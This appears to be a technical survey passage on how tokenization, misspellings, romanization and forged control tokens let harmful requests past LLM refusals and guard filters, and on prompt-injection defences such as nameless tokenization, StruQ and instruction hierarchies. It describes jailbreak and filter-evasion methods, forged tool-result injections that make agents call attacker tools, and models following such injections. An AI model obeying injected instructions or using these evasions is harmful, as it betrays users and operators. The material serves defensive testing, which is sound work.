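Romanization, writing a language in Latin letters instead of its own script, helps separate the two causes because it changes nearly all the characters and tokens without adding a second language. Ifebi and colleagues found that harmful requests in Hindi succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 15 per cent of the time in ordinary translation and 99 per cent in Latin letters. They count successes generously, so 99 per cent is probably too high, but the model would have to be confused very often for that to explain the whole difference. Success fell to zero for French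 written partly in Cyrillic, so an unfamiliar script doesn't always help an attacker. *BanglaShield* (2026) also reports that romanizing Bangla made models worse at recognising harmful prompts and made their replies less safe. A program romanized the text and nobody checked the output, which may be less natural than what people write.

Therefore, neither mixed language nor misspelling is necessary for refusal to fail. The two theories are compatible, and Aswal and Jaiswal's results fit a combination of them better than either alone.

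### Misspelled requests in plain English

*SORRY-Bench* (2024) is useful for testing plain English because it includes rewritten versions of its 440 unsafe requests. *PsychoSafe* (2026) lists misspellings, slang and uncommon dialects among the rewriting styles. The main measure is the fulfilment rate, the share of replies that do what the request asks.

Slang is a useful comparison because it often replaces a word with another ordinary word instead of breaking it up. If a model's fulfilment rate rises as much for slang as for misspellings, the informal style is a more likely cause than fragmentation. Testers should also keep a model's reasoning setting the same for every style. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) found that turning on Qwen3's reasoning mode raised the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes tested, for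 example from 31.7 to 40.8 per cent for the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

Refusal can fail even when every word of the request is intact. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues weakened refusal in a variety of open models by adding a space or another single character to the end of the input. Researchers who find that respelling a harmful word reduces refusals should therefore check whether an equally small change elsewhere in the input has the same effect.

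### Setting up a respelling test

A good test starts with requests in a single language and changes one thing at a time. Besides the original request, testers can use four versions:

| Version | What changes | What more harmful answers would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive words split differently | Tokens only | The segmentation weakens refusal |
| Sensitive words in an informal spelling with as many tokens as the original | Characters, and which tokens appear | The spelling matters without fragmentation |
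| Sensitive words respelled so that they fragment | Characters and number of tokens | Either cause, or both |
| The same number of ordinary words respelled | Characters and tokens elsewhere | Careless writing in general weakens refusal |

The second version may be hard to find for some words, so testers can run likely spellings through the tokenizer and keep those that don't increase the number of tokens. In the last two versions, the edits should add about the same number of tokens. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from either which words changed or how much changed. The first version needs access to token identifiers, so on a closed model testers can measure the harm that respelling does but can only narrow down the cause.

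To check whether the model understands the respelled words, testers can put the same words into harmless sentences and ask it about those sentences. A respelled "kill", for example, can appear in the question about a Python process. For the harmful requests, they should count refusals, relevant harmful answers and all other responses separately, and divide each count by the total number of attempts. The relevance rate alone can mislead because it excludes refusals. If a model refuses 99 requests and gives one relevant answer, its relevance rate is 100 per cent, but this is very little evidence of whether it understood the 99 requests it refused.

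To measure how the model treats ordinary users, testers should choose the spellings before they see any replies. Real users' messages are a better source than invented errors, if the testers have permission to use them. As with segmentations, testers should report the risk from an attacker separately, using spellings chosen by a search.

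## Checking that filters and the model read the same text

If the chat model reads "gadren" as "garden" but the filter that checks requests first doesn't, a user can misspell a harmful word in the same way so that the filter misses it but the model still understands it. The filter can also block harmless messages because of typos. Testers therefore need to measure both the false-negative rate (the share of harmful requests that the filter misses) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless requests that it blocks).

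### Where the two readings diverge

The filter's text and the model's text can differ even before tokenization. Some systems normalize text first, for example by converting capitals to lower case or replacing lookalike characters with ordinary letters. If a service normalizes only the filter's copy, the model still receives the original. Testers can find such differences by logging and comparing the exact text that enters each tokenizer.

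A service could also correct the spelling before the filter and the model read the text, but automatic correction is unreliable. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested it on harmless maths problems and yes/no questions with misspelled words. A detector looked for the errors, partly by checking which words the tokenizer had split into unusually many pieces. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged words that were errors, was 0.77 to 0.81 out of 1. Its false-repair rate was 22 to 25 per cent, so a program that rewrote every flagged word would also have damaged correct ones. Repair did not significantly improve accuracy in any of eight combinations of model and task, and it significantly reduced accuracy in one.

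The next step is to run the same messages through both tokenizers and compare how they split the important words. Two BPE tokenizers can split the same text differently because their vocabularies differ. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that random sequences of 20 tokens from DeBERTa, a family of small classifiers, became about 35 tokens under the tokenizer of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model. The gap would probably be smaller for ordinary sentences. The researchers suggest, without having tested it, that this mismatch makes it harder to transfer an attack from one classifier to the other, so different tokenizers may sometimes help the defender.

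*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) points out that a filter may also fail to interpret disguised text that the model can read because the two were trained on different data. A small filter trained on little informal Hindi could have this problem even if it used the model's own tokenizer.

Testers should also check how much text the filter reads. Meta's *Prompt Guard*, a classifier for detecting attacks on chat models, takes 512 tokens at a time, and Meta recommends splitting longer prompts and scanning every piece. Misspellings add tokens, so they may push a message that normally fits past the limit. A filter with a longer limit can still miss harmful text within it. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe a small guard model for Russian and English that labelled a harmful request safe when they padded it with roughly 80,000 filler tokens.

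### Guard models with the chat model's own tokenizer

Geh and colleagues tested LlamaGuard with Llama 3 and ShieldGemma with Gemma 2. Each guard model shares a tokenizer with the chat model it protects. They reused the non-canonical segmentations they had selected by search to make the chat models comply. The table gives the share of harmful requests each guard missed, first in canonical and then in non-canonical tokens.

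| Requests | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520) | 3.27% → 16.15% | 53.27% → 63.27% |
| Malicious (100) | 9.00% → 16.00% | 79.00% → 86.00% |
| Masterkey (45) | 33.33% → 55.56% | 80.00% → 86.67% |

Changing the segmentation of AdvBench requests raised LlamaGuard's misses from 17 to 84 and ShieldGemma's from 277 to 329. ShieldGemma was already missing more than half of the requests before the change. A tester who ran only the altered requests might blame the tokenizer for ShieldGemma's entire miss rate of 63 per cent, although restoring the canonical tokens would lower it by only ten points.

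The cut-off for blocking may explain part of that poor baseline. Geh and colleagues counted a request as blocked when the guard gave "unsafe" a probability above 0.5. In a separate test with canonical tokens, the average probability ShieldGemma gave "unsafe" was 0.21 for harmful questions and 0.00 for harmless ones. A lower cut-off might catch many more harmful requests while blocking few harmless ones, although we can't tell how many from averages. By contrast, *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guard models, found that the ShieldGemma models blocked too much, with false-positive rates well above their false-negative rates. A guard's baseline evidently depends on the test set and perhaps on the settings, so a service needs to measure it on requests like those it receives.

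LlamaGuard's results show why the test should include harmless requests. When Geh and colleagues wrapped the 520 AdvBench requests in a fictional or professional scenario, LlamaGuard missed only one. But it also gave harmless questions in the same wrapping an average "unsafe" probability of 0.95, so it was mostly reacting to the wrapping. Non-canonical tokens barely changed the average for harmless questions, from 0.02 to 0.03, but lowered the average for harmful ones from 0.91 to 0.84.

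A guard that shares the model's tokenizer can still miss harmful input that the model can interpret. For this attack, sharing a tokenizer can even be a disadvantage, because the service can pass the caller's token IDs straight to the guard. A guard with a different tokenizer has to receive decoded text, which it then tokenizes in its own canonical form. Decoding and retokenizing the input gives any guard the same protection.

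An attack on the whole service succeeds only if the guard misses the request and the model answers it. LlamaGuard missed 16.15 per cent of the altered AdvBench requests, and 23.65 per cent of Llama 3's replies to them received the top rating for harm. If the two failures were independent, both would happen together in

0.1615 × 0.2365 ≈ 0.038,

or about 4 per cent of attempts. If the requests that the guard missed were also the ones that the model always answered, the figure would be 16 per cent. Testers should therefore record both results for each request, since the two separate averages can't reveal the overlap.

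### Misspelled requests and harmless look-alikes

Respelling is a bigger problem for filters because decoding and retokenizing leave it unchanged. Aswal and Jaiswal ran their 460 harmful prompts through OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged about 61 per cent of the English versions and 7.39 per cent (34 prompts) of the phonetic versions. GPT-4o-mini understood and answered about half of the phonetic prompts, so the filter missed many requests that the model could read. The comparison leaves out the mixed prompts with ordinary spelling, so it can't separate the effect of the spelling from that of the Hindi. The service also missed about 39 per cent of the English prompts, and better handling of misspellings wouldn't fix that.

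Oblakov and colleagues provide a better model for a paired test. They took 345 harmful Russian requests and matched them with harmless ones on related subjects, such as drugs and pharmacology. They then disguised both kinds in eight ways, including random capitals, informal rewriting and typing with the wrong keyboard layout. These are the results for five of the 15 guards they compared:

| Guard | Harmful missed, ordinary → disguised | Harmless blocked, ordinary → disguised |
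|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8% → 15% | 3% → 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 10% → 21% | 3% → 3% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% → 13% | 2% → 13% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 43% → 38% | 2% → 8% |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 38% → 16% | 7% → 24% |

Llama-Guard-4 missed far fewer harmful requests when the text was disguised, but it also blocked far more harmless ones. The strange text itself probably made it more likely to block a request.

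The last column overstates the increase somewhat, because the ordinary harmless requests include several thousand that have no disguised version. In a separate run using only the 450 that do, HiveTraceGuard-Pro's false-positive rate rose from 5.3 to 13.9 per cent. Its developers also wrote this test and used it while building the guard, which gives their model an advantage over the others.

HiveTraceGuard-Pro's error rates differ widely across the eight disguises, which the averages don't show. The guard blocked 26.2 per cent of harmless requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout and missed 30.7 per cent of harmful requests that had been rewritten informally. An earlier version missed 67.5 per cent of harmful wrong-layout requests. The conversion table used in its training handled six letters differently from the one used in the test. The miss rate fell to 12.5 per cent after the team aligned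 the tables and rebalanced the training data, but the team made both changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. Testers should include disguises that the guard's developers didn't train it on.

Over six rounds of added training data, the team repeatedly found that when the model caught more disguised harmful requests, it also blocked more disguised harmless ones, or the reverse. They used only a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, so they can't say whether a larger one would avoid this trade-off.

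Testers should also compare the filter's decisions on the ordinary and misspelled versions of each request. Suppose a filter misses 10 of 100 harmful requests in ordinary spelling and 15 when they are misspelled. Misspelling could have made the filter miss five requests it had caught, or miss twelve it had caught and catch seven it had missed. In the second case, the filter's decisions are much less stable than the totals suggest.

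### Does one type of tokenizer make a safer filter?

*TokenBreak* (2025) tests how small changes to the input affect text classifiers with different tokenizers. The changes caused no failures in three classifiers with Unigram tokenizers, while three with WordPiece tokenizers had a mean failure rate of 55.62 per cent. A developer might conclude that Unigram is the safer choice.

The comparison can't establish that the Unigram tokenizer made its models resist the changes, because it has only one classifier for each combination of tokenizer and task. Each type of tokenizer also came with its own family of models, which differed in other ways, so the Unigram family's architecture or pretraining could have produced the same results. Separating these causes would require training several copies of one architecture on the same data and changing only the tokenizer.

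In another *TokenBreak* experiment, placing a Unigram tokenizer in front of the existing classifiers cut the mean failure rate from 33.09 to 12.63 per cent. Since the classifiers stayed the same, this is better evidence that tokenization causes some of the failures, but more than a third of them remained.

*TokenBreak* itself cites a contrary report by Chester on Prompt Guard 2, a Meta guard model that also uses Unigram. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* says Meta had already refined this version's tokenization to resist fragmented tokens and manipulated spaces. A developer choosing a filter should therefore rely on its measured error rates and give little weight to the tokenizer type.

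### Filtering text because it looks strange

Other filters ignore meaning and look for unusual text. One common measure is perplexity, which expresses how poorly a language model predicts a text. For n tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)).

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Odd spelling raises perplexity because the model gives the resulting tokens lower probabilities.

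Aswal and Jaiswal measured perplexity with GPT-2. Their harmful prompts averaged 23.40 in English and 419.80 in the phonetic version, so perplexity easily detects the unusual writing. But harmless prompts in the same phonetic style averaged 440.20, so a filter strict enough to stop the harmful prompts would also block harmless ones from people who write that way.

Zychlinski and Kainan propose a measure that takes less computation, the average number of characters per token. Tokenizers have long tokens for common words but split encoded text into short ones. In one example, an English passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens under GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.79 characters per token. With every letter shifted three places along the alphabet, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.09 characters per token. Their filter blocks text that falls below a threshold, which ranges from 2.69 for Qwen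 3 to 2.92 for GPT-4o. It was at least 99 per cent accurate on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. In their tests, perplexity alone did not clearly separate plain prompts from encoded ones.

A single misspelled word is much harder to judge than those prompts, which were encoded from beginning to end. Suppose we tokenize "Water the garden today" and "Water the gadren today" with the invented merge table from the start of the report, and that "Water", "the" and "today" are one token each. Both sentences have 22 characters, including spaces.

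| Sentence | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|
| Water the garden today | 5 | 22/5 = 4.40 |
| Water the gadren today | 8 | 22/8 = 2.75 |

One typing error lowers a harmless sentence to 2.75 characters per token, which would fail at GPT-4o's threshold and pass at Qwen 3's. This example only illustrates the arithmetic, because the thresholds belong to real tokenizers. Adding "because it has not rained for a week" brings the misspelled sentence to 59 characters and 16 tokens, a ratio of 3.69, which is well above every threshold. The same averaging would let a misspelled harmful word through in a long request.

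Zychlinski and Kainan address this by checking a short window of tokens at a time. A window of five tokens covering only " gadren" has 7/5, or 1.4, characters per token, so the filter would catch it in a sentence of any length. The filter would probably also catch unusual surnames, product codes and ordinary typos.

The filter wrongly rejects much more text in languages that the tokenizer always fragments. Under Qwen3's tokenizer, a correctly spelled Gujarati message has a ratio close to 1 and would always fail. Zychlinski and Kainan saw the filter's accuracy drop sharply for Chinese and Arabic, so they added a second check that uses GPT-2's tokenizer to recognise such scripts. That tokenizer breaks many non-Latin characters into several tokens, each of which produces at least one symbol when decoded separately. The check decodes each token separately and divides the total length of the output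 by the length of the original text. For a Chinese greeting of three characters and six tokens, the result is at least 6/3 = 2, whereas for English it is 1.

The second check lets the filter exempt Chinese and Arabic, but the filter then no longer protects against disguised text in those languages. Zychlinski and Kainan leave such attacks aside because they found little concrete evidence that the attacks work. An English-centred tokenizer is likely to fragment Hindi in Latin letters, but this text gets no exemption because its result is also 1. A service that uses either measure should report false positives separately for each language and script. It could also send strange-looking messages to another, slower check instead of blocking them.

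### Reading the model's own values

A developer can avoid a second tokenizer by training a probe on the chat model's activations. The probe works from the same tokens that the model receives, but ordinary typing errors can still make it miss malicious prompts. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe to detect malicious prompts from Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the user's message. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, it caught 97.4 per cent of malicious ones. This fell to 85.4 per cent after an average of 3.3 character edits per prompt, mostly near the end of the message.

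David and colleagues measured how far a typing error rotated the model's activations. The average rotation was 43 to 56 degrees at the altered token, but about ten tokens later the effect was below 15 per cent of its original size. A probe that reads only the last position is therefore vulnerable to errors just before it. The typing errors tested didn't change the number of tokens, so added fragmentation can't explain the rotation.

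Training the probe on misspelled prompts raised its detection rate on them to 93.84 per cent. Changing where the probe read the model's activations worked better. The researchers added about 30 fixed tokens after the user's message, read the activations at the end of them, and removed the tokens before the model replied. The probe then caught 99.26 per cent of malicious prompts with ordinary spelling and 98.65 per cent of misspelled ones.

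These rates come from prompts drawn from the same datasets as the training examples. When David and colleagues tested the probes on datasets left out of training, the original probe caught only 38.9 per cent of malicious prompts without typing errors, and the version with the added tokens caught 47.2 per cent. For a service that receives unfamiliar kinds of requests, this is a much larger weakness than the typing errors.

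## Keeping untrusted text from imitating control tokens

The sentence "End every summary with the word 'tulip'" is harmless, so a filter has no reason to block it. The model should follow it if it comes from the service's operator, but not if it comes from a web page that a user wants summarized. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model is only supposed to process. An attacker who forges control tokens can make part of that text look like someone else's message.

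### How ordinary characters become a reserved identifier

The chat template joins the messages and their markers into one string. Before applying any merges, the tokenizer searches this whole string for its added tokens, which are vocabulary entries that developers put in by hand, and replaces each exact match with the token's identifier. The string doesn't show whether a marker came from the template or from a message.

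Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The marker that opens the assistant's turn normally becomes a single token with the ID 32001, but with the split_special_tokens option on, the same characters become six ordinary tokens. Willison was relaying a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the problem to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

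A model can also write a control token. In 2023, GPT-4 was answering a question about a tokenizer when it produced its end-of-text marker and began writing about obesity. Carlini (2023), in *Little Bobby*, suspects that the marker ended one document and started another. Typing the marker into the prompt did not have this effect.

Forged tokens can also cause ordinary software faults. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), text that spelled special tokens was enough to trigger one in vLLM from version 0.6.1 until the fix in 0.20.0. If a prompt contained an image placeholder but no image, the error could shut down the server process, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026).

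### The usual fix misses the tool markers

Yang and colleagues started from the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and kept the 256 that had a chat template, at least one control token and a tokenizer they could load safely. When they put control strings into a user message, the tokenizer produced a reserved identifier for all 256 models. Willison had hoped that the standard function for applying a chat template would prevent this, but forged markers got through it in 99.6 per cent of cases.

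Even with split_special_tokens switched on, untrusted text could still imitate control tokens in 56.6 per cent of the tokenizers. The option affects only tokens that the model's configuration labels as special, and developers often leave that label off the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The option failed for 84.7 per cent of the 59 Qwen models but for none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

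Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found much the same in a separate survey of 400 chat models. Many of the models share a tokenizer, so there were only 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of these, used by 255 models, the option left tool or reasoning markers intact. It gives no error when it does this, so a developer who tests it only on the user-turn marker will see it work and may assume that tool results are safe too.

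### Nameless tokenization

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to encode the template's markers separately from all other text. They copy the tokenizer and, in the copy, empty the table that links added tokens to their characters. The control tokens keep their identifiers and embeddings, but the copy cannot produce them from any text, hence the name "nameless tokenization". The program that builds the prompt inserts the template's markers directly as identifiers and sends all other text through the copy.

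If C is the set of reserved identifiers that the template uses and E is the content encoder, the guarantee is

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t.

Nameless tokenization doesn't require a list of the strings an attacker might try. The researchers tested several defences on 16,415 altered versions of control strings. Standard tokenization produced a reserved identifier for 27.3 per cent of them, split_special_tokens for 5.1 per cent and nameless tokenization for none. In the tulip example, nameless tokenization would turn the forged system marker on the web page into a few ordinary tokens, and the only real system marker would be the operator's.

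Nameless tokenization still passes every character of a message to the model. Filters that delete, mask or rewrite control strings also keep out forged control tokens, but they damage text that legitimately contains those strings, such as programming documentation. Yang and colleagues compared the approaches on 200 tasks in which models had to copy, identify, count or redact control strings. Accuracy was 59.9 per cent with nameless tokenization, 24.1 per cent with the best filter and 8.5 per cent with standard tokenization. The standard score is so low partly because a model that tries to copy a control string may emit the real control token and end its own reply.

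Such an encoder is easy to get wrong. Zhan and colleagues built a similar one and found that calling the BPE component directly drops leading spaces and emoji, yet works on the plain marker strings a developer would probably test. Kimi-K2 needs extra care because five of its tool identifiers are in the base vocabulary, so emptying the added-token table doesn't remove them. Testers should encode every control string as message content, check that the result contains no reserved identifiers, and confirm that accented text and emoji decode correctly.

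Nameless tokenization also conflicts with retokenization, a defence against unusual segmentations. If a service decodes a whole prompt and runs the standard tokenizer on it, a forged marker in the text becomes a reserved identifier. To avoid this, the service has to retokenize each message separately with the content encoder.

### Does the model respond to the identifier or the look of the marker?

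A forged marker might work because of its reserved identifier or because the text looks like the start of a new message. To separate these explanations, Yang and colleagues took 296 short texts that five models had to classify or answer questions about, and added an instruction to ignore the task and reply with a fixed code. The instruction appeared with no marker, after markers encoded as ordinary text, or after the same markers with their real identifiers. The markers closed the user's turn, supplied a short assistant reply and opened a new user turn.

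With a system message that only described the task, the average success rate was 62.4 per cent without markers, 92.8 per cent with markers written as ordinary text, and 99.9 per cent with the markers' real token identifiers. The appearance of the markers therefore added 30.4 points and the identifiers only 7.1, but the identifiers could have added at most 7.2. Ministral-3-8B left more room for a difference. Its rates were 3.0, 67.2 and 100 per cent, so the identifiers added 32.8 points. Models followed a differently worded instruction 85.0 per cent of the time without any marker. For that instruction, appearance added 7.0 points and the identifiers lowered success by 1.2 points.

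The researchers then added a warning to the system message, telling the model to treat the user message as data and ignore any instructions in it.

| Success with the warning | No marker | Marker as text | Real identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
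| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

On average, the identifiers now added about 27 points and appearance added about 10. Nearly all of the identifiers' effect came from Llama and Ministral, which ignored the plain instruction but followed it after a forged turn. They may have applied the warning only to the message that the forged marker closed and treated what followed as a new request. GPT-OSS-20B followed the instruction almost every time, with or without a forged turn, so blocking the identifiers did not protect it.

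### Why tool results give a different answer

Zhan and colleagues found that the identifiers had a much larger effect when the forged markers were in tool results. They gave a model a user's task and a tool result containing an instruction to call a harmful tool. The forged markers closed the tool result, opened a system turn for the instruction and then reopened the user's turn. An attack succeeded if the model called the attacker's tool. Encoding the markers as ordinary text makes the prompt longer, so the researchers split ordinary words in the comparison version to add the same number of tokens, while keeping the markers' identifiers.

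| Model | Real identifiers | Same markers as text | No markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

The reserved identifiers added 58 points for Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Yang and colleagues found that they added 0.3 for the same model when the system message had no warning. The results probably differ because the injected text was in a different place. Models already tend to follow instructions in a user message, so an attacker who can write there gains little from forging a boundary. Models are less likely to follow instructions in a tool result, and a reserved identifier makes those instructions look as if they came from someone with more authority.

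This would also explain why nameless tokenization made one attack more successful. When Yang and colleagues forged a system turn inside a user message, removing the identifiers raised the attack's average success rate from 46.9 to 68.0 per cent, and from 25.7 to 90.9 per cent for Llama. Without real boundaries, the instruction stays in the user's message, where the model is inclined to follow it. The forged block for Llama also ended by opening an empty user turn, which may have distracted the model from the instruction when the identifiers were real. Services can reduce this risk by putting retrieved documents in tool results instead of user messages.

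Tests with forged tool results suggest the same, but the data are limited. Only two of Yang and colleagues' five models had a tool role. Removing the identifiers cut the attack's average success rate on those two from 33.1 to 7.4 per cent, almost entirely because the rate on Qwen-3.8-27B fell from 66.2 to 14.5 per cent. With the warning in the system message, the rate on Qwen fell from 53.4 to 0.7 per cent. Zhan and colleagues forged tool results on four models and found that including the identifiers raised the success rate by 9.4 to 19.9 percentage points. The split_special_tokens option often misses these markers.

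Qwen3-8B is the exception in the table. It recognised the forged turn from its text nearly as well as from its identifiers, apparently by reasoning. With reasoning mode off, success with text markers dropped from 75.3 to 35.8 per cent, while success with real identifiers rose slightly. A tester who changes the reasoning mode between runs could mistake this drop for an effect of the tokenizer.

An earlier study reported that splitting Qwen3-8B's markers made no difference. Zhan and colleagues attributed this to how the study measured the effect. It used the probability of the attacker's tool call once the model had already begun to write a call, which was above 99 per cent in every case and so could hardly show a difference. When Zhan and colleagues let the model write freely, the same kind of split lowered the attack's success rate by 54 points.

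The effect is smaller in complete tasks, where an attack succeeds only if an agent (a model that uses tools over several steps) carries out the attacker's goal. On a set of banking tasks, encoding the markers as text cut the success rate of attacks on Llama from 22.5 to 6.7 per cent.

### Ordinary text that works like a marker

An attacker who can't produce a reserved identifier can look for ordinary text with a similar effect. Zhan and colleagues tried more than 100 alternative spellings of the markers on each model, chose the best on one set of cases and tested it on another. Against Llama, the best spelling succeeded 92.2 per cent of the time, compared with 98.0 per cent for an attacker free to use the real identifiers. Across the four models, blocking the identifiers lowered this attacker's success rate by only 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points.

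For three of the models, the best replacements were ordinary tokens whose embeddings lie close to those of the control tokens. To test whether the embedding was responsible, the researchers kept Llama's reserved tokens but replaced their embeddings with those of the nearest ordinary tokens. The attack succeeded as often as before. So the guarantee of nameless tokenization covers identifiers, but not everything that a model might treat as a boundary.

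Closed models have the same weakness. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) put fake user messages into tool results, using markers that were only ordinary text. For comparison, they had the real user request the same malicious tasks. Claude Opus 5 complied with the fake requests about as often as the real ones (29.7 and 28.6 per cent), as did GPT-5.4 (47.8 and 49.8 per cent). The researchers let the attacker insert any characters into the tool result, whereas some real tools would remove or alter the markers.

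These attacks combined fake markers with text that sounded like a user's. Writing style alone can mislead a model, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models go by style when it conflicts with the role markers. Edelman and colleagues tested the two cues separately by asking models who had sent a passage. Style rarely misled Gemini 3.6 Flash but fake markers often did, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes over style. Training Qwen3.5-27B to resist one cue gave it little or no resistance to the other, so developers need to test both.

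### Training models to separate instructions from data

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, proposed structured queries, in which an application sends its instruction and the untrusted data separately. A program joins them with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. The developers then fine-tune the model on a mix of ordinary examples and examples whose data contains an extra instruction, which the correct reply always ignores. This cut the success rate of handwritten attacks to 2 per cent or less, with almost no loss in the quality of replies. An attack that used the model's gradients to search for effective text still succeeded 58 per cent of the time on Llama, down from 97 per cent. The filter also deletes double hash signs, which would damage headings in Markdown documents.

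OpenAI trains its models on an instruction hierarchy with more levels: system, developer, user and tool, in descending order of authority. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it as a set B of acceptable replies that shrinks as the model takes each source into account. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy source i, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

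Suppose the operator requires English and the user asks for a summary of a web page. If the page contains an instruction to reply in French, the model ignores that instruction because it conflicts with the operator's. But an instruction to end the summary with "tulip" conflicts with neither the operator's nor the user's, so the rule, read literally, would let it through, whereas structured queries would reject it. The operator can close this gap with a system message that forbids following instructions in documents.

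Training GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts raised its average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent, but its win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 per cent and its user preference score from 0.46 to 0.40. Such training also makes correct labels more important because, as *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out, a model that has learned to trust privileged roles will give more influence to any text that carries their tags. Zhan and colleagues saw signs of this in three pairs of models. In each pair, the instruction-tuned version favoured real control tokens more strongly than the base version did.

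Badly designed training can make an agent much less useful. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that when every practice injection came at the end of the data, Llama-3.3-70B learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In agent tasks that was often the user's request, and the model completed only 15.5 per cent of them, down from 59.8 per cent before training. Moving about half of the injections to the beginning raised the completion rate to 84.5 per cent. Attacks then succeeded 1.9 per cent of the time, slightly more than with every injection at the end (0 per cent) but far less than before training (14.7 per cent).

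Another approach marks every data token, not just the boundaries. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of each data token by 90 degrees, two numbers at a time, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The word "end" then has one embedding in an instruction and another on a web page, and forged markers can't change which one the model receives. The researchers reported similar usefulness with and without the rotation. Yang and colleagues tested a released ASIDE model and found that almost no attack worked, but its accuracy on ordinary tasks was 74.7 per cent, against 86.1 per cent for the matching model without the rotation. The loss may be specific to that model or to tasks with short, fixed answers, since Zverev and colleagues mostly had another model judge longer replies.

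Combining defences doesn't always help. Yang and colleagues also tested a related model trained with ISE, which adds a learned set of numbers to each embedding to mark the token's role. Adding nameless tokenization cut the success rate of forged user turns from 26.0 to 2.0 per cent but raised the rate for forged system turns from 20.6 to 63.2 per cent. Developers need to test the combination they plan to use against each kind of forged turn.

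A service can also check whether the model has mistaken a tool result for a user's message, because it records where each message came from. Edelman and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from a model's activations whether each token belonged to a tool result. They used conversations filled with random tokens so that the probe couldn't rely on style. The service flags a tool result if the probe classifies any part of it as something else. This method separated clean conversations from successful forgeries almost perfectly, and better than probes trained on real injections did. It can't catch an injection that the model correctly attributes to a web page but follows anyway.

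## How people recover words when boundaries or spellings are damaged

People also have to find words in what they read and hear, but they do it without a tokenizer. If a damaged sentence is hard for both people and a model, part of the difficulty probably lies in the text. The tokenizer is a more likely cause if people cope easily with a change that makes a model fail, although people and models differ in many other ways.

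### Reading without spaces

Much of the evidence on reading comes from eye tracking, in which a camera records where readers look and for how long. Their eyes stop on a word for about a quarter of a second, called a fixation, then jump ahead or sometimes back. Difficult text usually leads to more and longer fixations, shorter jumps and more backward movements.

People used to spaces show all of these signs when they read without them. *Reading without spaces* (Mirault, Snell and Grainger, 2019) cites a slowdown of 40 to 70 per cent from earlier work, including a 1998 study by Rayner, Fischer and Pollatsek. Veldre, Drieghe and Andrews give a drop in reading speed of 30 to 50 per cent. If the first range refers to extra time, the two are closer than they look, because taking 40 to 70 per cent longer lowers reading speed by 29 to 41 per cent. The 1998 study also found that the gap between rare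 and common words widened without spaces, so spaces seem to help people recognise words as well as aim their eyes.

*Reading without spaces revisited*, by the same three researchers as the 2019 study, tested how much the rest of a sentence helps people read each word. People read normal sentences and the same words shuffled, with and without spaces. Shuffling made reading harder in both cases. On some measures, such as total time looking at each word, normal word order helped more when there were no spaces, but on backward eye movements it helped more when there were spaces.

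In the same experiment, readers of unspaced text moved their eyes further when the word they were looking at was longer. Without spaces, they could know a word's length only by identifying it, so they were recognising words and using them to find the boundaries. A tokenizer works in the opposite order, fixing every boundary before the model has recognised any words.

If readers depend so heavily on recognising words, damaging the words should hurt them more when the spaces are also missing. Mirault and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 32 French speakers and 104 seven-word sentences. In half of the trials, three words each had two neighbouring consonants swapped, never among the first two or last two letters. The swap added 67 milliseconds to the total time readers spent looking at a word in spaced text and 83 in unspaced text. The extra 16 milliseconds did not appear in the first fixation,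 so the combined damage probably mattered most after the reader's first look. Readers correctly judged whether a particular word had appeared in the sentence 98.5 per cent of the time with spaces and 89.8 per cent without.

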